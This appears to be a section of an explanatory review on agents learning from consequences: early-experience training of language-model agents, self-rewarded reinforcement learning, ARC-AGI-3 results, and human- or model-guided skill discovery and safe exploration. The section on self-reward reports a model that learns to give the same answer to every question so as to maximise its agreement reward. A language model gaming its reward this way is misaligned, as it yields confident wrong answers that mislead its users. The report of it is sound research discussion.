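A language model also starts with a great deal of prior knowledge, acquired from human text instead of evolution. The model is a network trained to predict the next word. It becomes an agent when a program shows it a description of its situation, such as the text of a web page, and carries out the action it writes, such as a click. The page that appears next is the sensory consequence. If the agent enters an impossible date on a flight-booking site, an error message appears, and the agent can learn from the message even though nobody has scored the attempt.

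Rewards are often hard to get on websites. A form may seem to go through without any sign of whether each entry was right, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2026). Most language-model agents therefore learn by imitation. Given records of an expert's states s_i and actions a_i, training minimises

−Σ log π(a_i | s_i),

which makes the expert's action more likely in each state. But the agent never finds out what happens after a wrong click. One mistake can take it to a page that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make another.

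### Trying what the expert didn't do

Zhang and colleagues' method, early experience, is meant for agents that don't yet have the measurable rewards on which Silver and Sutton's "era of experience" depends. It collects data as follows:

1. Take a state s_i from a demonstration, in which the expert took action a_i.
2. Let the model propose several other actions.
3. Carry out each one and record the state that follows.

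Each record is a triple (s, a, s′), like those of the robot in the flat, and there can be up to about ten times as many records as expert actions. The researchers tested two ways of using the records.

In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the results by minimising

−Σ log p(s′ | s, a).

The states are text, so predicting them is ordinary next-word prediction. Suppose the expert booked a flight for 5 May with a return on 12 May. The agent tries a return on 2 May, and the site displays "Return date must follow departure date". If the model gives each of these six words a probability of 50%, its loss is 4.2. If training raises each probability to 95%, the loss falls to 0.3. The model then trains on the expert's actions as usual. It uses the same weights to predict pages and choose actions, so learning about invalid dates can affect which dates the agent enters. The world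 model is implicit because the agent doesn't plan with it, whereas Dreamer trains its policy on imagined trajectories.

In self-reflection, the model sees what followed the expert's action and what followed its own, and writes an explanation c of why the expert's was better. It then learns to produce the explanation and the expert's action from the original state alone, by minimising

−Σ log p(c, a_i | s_i).

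For the flight, the explanation c might be that a return on 2 May would come before the departure, while 12 May fits the traveller's plan for a week away. In an example from a simulated shop, the expert picks a blue shirt for $15 and the agent picks a red one for $30. The explanation is that the red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 limit, a consideration that also applies to other purchases.

Both versions need a way to return to the same state before trying each alternative. This is easy in a simulated shop but harder on a real airline's site, where trying an alternative might buy a ticket.

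### Results in eight environments

Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion weights each. The table shows the results for the largest, Llama 3.1 8B. Values are success rates in per cent, except for the search questions, where they measure how well the words of the model's answer match those of the correct answer.

| Environment | No further training | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
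|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (tools in several domains) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (search questions) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
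| WebArena-Lite (website tasks) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

World modelling and self-reflection both beat imitation for every model in every environment, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. The average gain was 5.0 points for world modelling and 6.5 for self-reflection. World modelling helped most in WebShop, where pages respond predictably to clicks, while self-reflection helped most in TravelPlanner, where an itinerary has to meet many conditions.

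The demonstrations usually contributed more than the agent's own experience. In ALFWorld, imitation raised the success rate by 55.5 points, and world modelling added 5.4. World modelling helped more in unfamiliar versions of the household tasks, raising the success rate from 63.3% with imitation alone to 78.1%. In unfamiliar versions of the software-tool tasks, it added only about a point for this model.

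Early experience also reduced how many demonstrations the agent needed. In WebShop, agents trained with early experience and an eighth of the demonstrations did better than an agent that imitated all of them, and in ALFWorld half were enough. World modelling kept improving as the agent tried more alternatives in each state, but self-reflection worked best with two to four. With more, some alternatives also led to success, which left less reason to prefer the expert's action.

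In three environments, the researchers then continued training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above average. With the same settings and number of steps, agents that began with early experience always finished ahead of those that began with imitation, though their lead grew in ALFWorld and shrank in some other cases. Agents that went straight to reinforcement learning, without demonstrations or early experience, performed worst, and their training was unstable.

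### How much the consequences contributed

These agents are not unsupervised by the definition in the first section. They start from a model trained on human text, and an expert chooses every state in which they try something. They also learn the expert's actions, either afterwards or at the same time. The experiments therefore show that learning from consequences helps when added to demonstrations, but not what an agent could learn from consequences alone. An agent that had to find its own way through a booking site might never reach the payment page.

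One comparison helps to show how much of the benefit comes from consequences and how much from the expert's choices. The model learned to prefer the expert's action to its own alternatives, without using the results of either. It scored 53.1% in WebShop and 82.8% in ALFWorld, improving on imitation by about half as much as world modelling did. Part of the benefit may therefore come from contrasting good actions with worse ones. However, this training collapsed within tens of steps, and the figures come from the best version before the collapse.

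In the other comparison, the model explained the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results. Training on these explanations lowered success from 47.3% to 25.0% in WebShop and from 80.5% to 74.2% in ALFWorld. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to explanations that may contain invented facts. Self-reflection avoids the problem by showing the model what happened. But it also shows which alternatives the expert rejected, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the consequences.

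Instructions that a model writes for itself can also be unhelpful. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite a benchmark in which reusable instructions that had been checked and selected raised agents' success rates by 16.2 points on average, while instructions the agents generated themselves lowered the rates by 1.3 points.

### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

A language model can also train without any consequences from outside. For example, it can answer the same mathematics question many times and receive a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the most common one. Or it can receive a higher reward when it is more certain of each word it writes.

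Such rewards work well at first. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model for its own certainty, and it did about as well on mathematics tests as a model rewarded for correct answers. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues, in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), rewarded agreement among a model's answers and also saw large early gains. With longer training, the model learned to give the same answer to every question, which produces perfect agreement. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that with several such rewards, performance eventually fell below its starting level. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), by Bingxiang He and colleagues, reported the same rise and fall across many methods. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the starting model and much less on the training settings.

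A small calculation shows where the early gains come from. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. With a penalty for moving away from the original model, the best new probability of each answer is proportional to

(old probability) × exp(r/β),

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, the common answer goes from 60% to 92%. If the common answer is right on seven questions out of ten, average accuracy rises from 54% to 67%. But on the other three questions, the chance of a correct answer falls from 40% to 8%. However long this continues, accuracy can't exceed the 70% that the model could have reached at the start by taking a vote.

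The reward brings in no news because the model calculates it entirely from its own outputs. Let T be a fact about the world, such as whether a booking site expects the day or the month first, and let θ and θ′ be the model's weights before and after training. If the training questions don't reveal T, then

I(T; θ′) ≤ I(T; θ),

where I is mutual information. The weights can't end up containing more information about T than they started with. An error message can add information because it depends on T.

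Self-agreement suits mathematics because the answer follows from the question, so a vote among the model's answers can bring out what it can already work out. The model can't work out a website's date format in this way. If it is confidently wrong about the format, training on self-agreement will make it more confident, whereas training it to predict the next page will give a high loss until it corrects the mistake.

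### Games without instructions

Some recent tests require an agent to work out both the rules and the goal by acting. The best known is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, select a cell and, in some games, undo its last move. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing changes while the agent thinks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the challenge into exploring, modelling the environment, setting a goal and planning.

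Agents score higher for using fewer actions. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, the agent earns (h/a)² for that level, up to a limit slightly above the human standard. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person would earn 1%, though in practice the foundation stops it at about five times the human number. Later levels count for more. The foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level.

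Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose rapidly during 2026. In March the best model scored 0.50%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows no improvement by 1 May. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores as high as 99.9%. The most recent results, released on 4 December, are in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

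| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps past reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup also keeps its reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. In one of these games, no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. This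 fits Nayebi's proof that an agent needs memory when different histories can lead to the same picture. An agent that forgets what it tried has to use more actions to learn the same information again.

The agents also appear to build explicit world models. GPT-6 Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In the standard setup, it cost less to run when it reasoned for longer, because it needed fewer moves. It scored 62.7% for $26,098 at the highest reasoning effort and 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort.

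Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built this procedure into the software around the model. The model first decides which cells form objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against everything it has observed, and uses the program to plan. With this software and no change to their weights, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the public games. When Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, the researchers reran that game with Fable 5 and kept the better score, so the figure does not come from a single attempt at each game.

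### What feedback the games still give

The games have no written instructions, but the agent does get some indication of its task. The standard prompt in March stated that the model was playing a game and that its goal was to win. When the agent completes a level, the next one begins, which shows that it has done something worth repeating. ARC Prize calls these signals sparse rewards. The first level is deliberately easy, and whatever the agent learns there about winning helps with the harder levels. In one game, random play completes the first level about once in 355 tries.

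Between these signals, the agent can learn only from how the picture changes. A person needs fewer than 5 actions for the first level of another game and about 50 for the sixth. During those 50 actions, an agent has to work out what each move does from its visible result, and most moves don't show whether it is closer to winning. In games with an undo action, the agent can take back a mistake, which makes exploring them safer than exploring a real flat.

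The high scores are therefore strong evidence that a language-model agent can learn unfamiliar rules from the results of a small number of actions, but weak evidence about unsupervised learning from scratch. The models had already learned about objects, puzzles and what winning usually involves from human text, and developers commonly use rewards in later training. *ARC-AGI-3* also warns that a developer could train a model on many artificial games of the same kind. The foundation keeps 110 of the games hidden and deliberately made them different from the public ones. This makes memorising solutions less useful, but a model could still use what it has learned from other games.

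## Experiments that add human guidance to unsupervised agents

To measure what an agent's own experience lacks, researchers can give an otherwise unsupervised agent a little human guidance and see how much it improves. Adding a language model gives a less clear measurement because the model brings so much human knowledge.

Suppose the robot in the flat has never touched the lamp, and predicts that pressing the switch is as likely to light it as ramming the stand is to break it. The two outcomes would be equally surprising, so a robot rewarded for novelty has no reason to prefer lighting the lamp to breaking it. A robot rewarded for empowerment would favour the intact lamp, because it can turn the lamp on and off. But it may also favour smashing a vase, because it can push the pieces into more arrangements than the whole vase. Even if the robot sees that its owner is upset, it needs a reason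 to count that as bad. People therefore have to provide guidance about what matters to them, directly or through something they have written or designed.

An agent that receives human guidance is no longer unsupervised. In most of these experiments, a program replaces the person and applies a fixed rule, and the final score often depends on the same rule. When it does, an improvement from guidance shows only that the agent lacked the rule. The agent may still have learned how its world works.

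### Learning what to avoid

One form of guidance is a choice between two recordings of the agent's behaviour. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, added such choices to LSD, the method that rewards each skill for moving far in its own direction. A network learns a reward r̂ from the choices by predicting that a person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

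exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over each clip. If driving around the lamp adds up to 2 and knocking it over adds up to 0, the predicted probability that the owner prefers the first clip is 88%. The agent's reward is then

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z + α·r̂(s, a),

where α sets the weight of the preferences.

The test took place in a circular room with four hazardous areas. The simulated person preferred paths that led far from the centre and avoided the hazards. A second policy then learned to reach random goals by choosing among the skills, without receiving information about the hazards.

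| How the agent learned its skills | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN, no preferences | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| LSD, no preferences | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| LSD with preferences | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |

Preferences from a simulated person cut LSD's hazard cost by 44% and lowered its success rate by only one percentage point. With 40 preferences, however, the skills matched the simulated person's wishes no better than LSD's did. The researchers also gave 1,400 preferences themselves in an hour, and a reward model trained on these produced results similar to those from the simulated person.

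Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, got much more out of 40 answers. Their simulated person labels clips of 20 steps as good, neutral or bad, and the method spreads these labels to nearby states in METRA's feature space. Let d_bad, d_neutral and d_good be the distances from a state to the nearest labelled state of each kind. The state's weight is

w(s) = (exp(−d_neutral) + 2·exp(−d_good)) / (exp(−d_bad) + exp(−d_neutral) + exp(−d_good)),

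and METRA's usual reward is multiplied by w(s). If the nearest bad state is at distance 1, the nearest neutral one at 3 and the nearest good one at 4, the weight is 0.2. If the good and bad states swap places, it is 1.8, so the same movement earns nine times as much.

This works because METRA gives similar features to states a few steps apart, and such states are usually about equally desirable. The assumption that nearby states are equally desirable is weakest for sudden accidents. An intact lamp and a broken one may be one step apart, so a label on one also affects the weight of the other.

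In one task, a simulated ant had to stay in the northern part of a plane. Its score was the number of permitted cells it visited minus the number of forbidden ones. METRA scored −1,426 and COLLIE scored 1,333. With only 10 labels, COLLIE averaged 801, though its runs varied widely. Forty labels with three options each contain at most about 63 bits of information, so the ant needed very little guidance. But it could not have learned this information by exploring, because north is better than south only if someone decides it is. In another task, labels from real people worked as well as simulated ones.

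### Choosing what to practise

Guidance can also show an agent which differences between states matter. In another experiment, Hussonnois and colleagues put simulated robots in a room with a box, and the simulated person preferred clips in which the box moved far. All five robots moved the box over more of the room than they did with LSD alone. LSD also rewards a robot for moving its own body, so it gives the robot no particular reason to practise with the box.

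Preferences are less useful when a person wants several kinds of behaviour. If an owner wants the robot to fetch, sweep and open doors, a choice between a fetching clip and a sweeping clip gives little information about how to do either. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) instead asked people to name the behaviour in each clip or label it "irrelevant". Each skill belongs to one named category and earns more reward when a classifier recognises that category in its behaviour. In a navigation test, skills learned from preferences covered the desired areas much less well once there were four or more areas, while skills learned from names covered up to 16.

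When the researchers chose clips at random, only 15% of the labels for a four-legged body and 2% for a one-legged one named a relevant behaviour, which gives a rough idea of how rarely the agents came across what people wanted. With 1,400 simulated labels, the method generally did better than unguided skill discovery after task practice. Before practice, it beat one unguided method even with only 40 labels. But the labels named the test tasks themselves, so the gain reflects advance knowledge of the tests as well as knowledge of what people generally care about.

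### Asking a language model what is interesting

In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 pick the more interesting image in each of 200,000 pairs, taken from a simulated desk with a robot arm. Each comparison cost about $0.002. A person making 1,400 comparisons an hour would need about 143 hours to do the same. They trained a reward network on GPT-4's answers, and the agent combined this reward with Plan2Explore's reward for disagreement between its models' predictions. The agent first looked for an interesting state and then tried actions there whose results its models predicted differently.

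Over 1 million steps, the guided arm handled most of the objects more often than arms trained with Plan2Explore or RND. Plan2Explore's arm mostly stretched, while RND's mostly moved around the middle of the desk and hit buttons. In two dungeon games, the guided agent found and used keys more often than Plan2Explore's agent. A new policy learned both games faster with the guided agent's world model than from scratch, but Plan2Explore's world model did not help consistently.

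An agent guided by interest alone, without the disagreement reward, hovered around a locked chest while carrying a key but seldom opened it. Standing there already counted as interesting, and opening the chest ended the episode.

The researchers supplied some of the guidance themselves. Their instructions for the desk described holding or pushing objects as interesting and merely stretching the arm as uninteresting, and a hand-written rule helped select the image pairs. But when GPT-4 wrote the description from a picture of the desk, the agent handled objects about as often as it did with the researchers' instructions. A model trained on human text can apparently supply much of the missing information about what matters to people.

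A person can also state a more specific wish in words. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) uses ChatGPT or Claude to turn the wish into a short program that checks the agent's sensor readings. For camera images, it uses CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to judge whether a view looks more like a robot standing normally or one flipping over. METRA's reward stays the same in acceptable states and is multiplied by α, usually 0, in unacceptable ones. When learning from images, the half-cheetah trained with METRA alone flipped over in more than 70% of episodes, while the guided one rarely flipped and covered a similar distance.

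The method also worked for a goal that is hard to write as a formula, a "twisted" humanoid. Ten people compared videos and picked the guided humanoid as more twisted 90% of the time. However, agents rewarded only with CLIP's scores learned to stay in one pose, so METRA's reward was still needed to make them move. Another limitation is that a multiplier of 0 removes the reward for an undesirable state but adds no penalty, so a robot might still break a lamp if that were the quickest way to a place with more reward.

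### Preventing the first accident

Labels on the agent's own behaviour come too late to prevent the first accident, because a person can call a broken lamp bad only after the robot has broken one. Methods that enforce safety during exploration need more information in advance:

- *Guardian* (2025) requires a rule that states, for every situation, which actions are allowed. The agent chooses only among those.
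- *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) requires a function that identifies violations. The agent first learns a safety policy from it, and during exploration it switches to that policy when necessary.
- *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) requires examples, including some in which an agent deliberately breaks the constraints, to learn where the safe region ends.

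In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) deal with an agent's uncertainty about what its actions will do. Their agent considers several models that fit its data and enforces the constraints in all of them. Someone still has to specify those constraints, for example that a robot must not go over the edge of the stairs. If any of the robot's models predicts that a route will take it over the edge, the robot has to choose another route. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the agent is very likely to stay safe throughout learning, and they tested the method on real robots.

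People may not have to write such rules themselves. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proposes learning skills from many people's preferences in a way that preserves the criteria they share. For example, one owner may want the robot to fetch and another may want it to sweep, but both want it to avoid breaking things.

The single-goal agents described earlier, which seek states whose representations are similar to the goal's, can also learn to avoid a place without being penalized for entering it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* tested this by giving every state in one room of a maze the negative of the goal's representation. Since all representations have length 1, the room's similarity to the goal became −1, the minimum. The agent avoided the room during and after training and found other ways to the goal. The test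 was preliminary, the researchers had to know in advance which states to mark, and the method does not guarantee that the agent will never enter the room.

### When guidance removes too much

Guidance can also prevent an agent from learning something it will need later. A robot that has learned never to flip over may be unable to get up after a fall.

Luan and colleagues' results contain evidence that guidance narrows exploration. The table shows roughly how many cells the simulated ant visited, calculated from the average scores and the average shares of permitted cells. The last column gives the counts when a hand-written rule replaced the labels.

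| Task | METRA: permitted cells / all cells | COLLIE: permitted / all | Hand-written rule: permitted / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the north | 490 / 2,410 | 1,380 / 1,420 | 1,500 / 1,620 |
| Stay within a limited area | 570 / 2,390 | 470 / 590 | 660 / 700 |
| Avoid holes | 1,780 / 2,390 | 1,280 / 1,420 | 1,310 / 1,320 |

In the north task, guidance redirected the ant's effort and almost tripled the number of permitted cells it visited. In the limited area, the ant guided by labels visited fewer permitted cells than METRA's ant, but the ant guided by the hand-written rule visited more, so imperfect labels probably caused the drop. Around the holes, even the hand-written rule reduced the number of permitted cells the ant visited by about a quarter. Luan and colleagues found that guided ants never explored the ground behind the holes. METRA gives a skill no extra reward for turning in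 behind a hole after passing it.

Strict guidance can stop exploration almost completely. When Yang and colleagues gave a four-legged agent no reward in states that looked like flipping, it stayed near its starting point and still flipped in some episodes. When they gave it a tenth of the usual reward in those states, it explored much more and did not flip at all. Agents asked to do two things at once, such as not flip and avoid an area, sometimes followed only one request or stopped moving.

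Safety constraints can also limit exploration. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, warn that heavy penalties for early violations can keep agents away from risky but rewarding places. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) reports that a network trained to predict danger becomes too cautious when rewards are rare, which can stop the agent from completing its task.

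The best evidence that guidance can harm later performance comes from the circular room, where the agent that put preferences first reached only 68.9% of its later goals, although all of them were in safe places. But part of the loss may come from its different way of making skills diverse. The later tasks in these experiments also mostly agreed with the guidance, so a stricter test would give the agent a task that its guidance had discouraged, such as getting up after a fall.

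One way to keep more behaviours available is to make the weight of the preferences, α, an input to the policy. Hussonnois and colleagues trained a single agent with many values of α. With α = 0, its skills resembled LSD's, and with higher values they avoided hazards more but covered less of the room. The owner can then lower α when a new task requires it, but the agent has to practise some behaviours the owner may never want.
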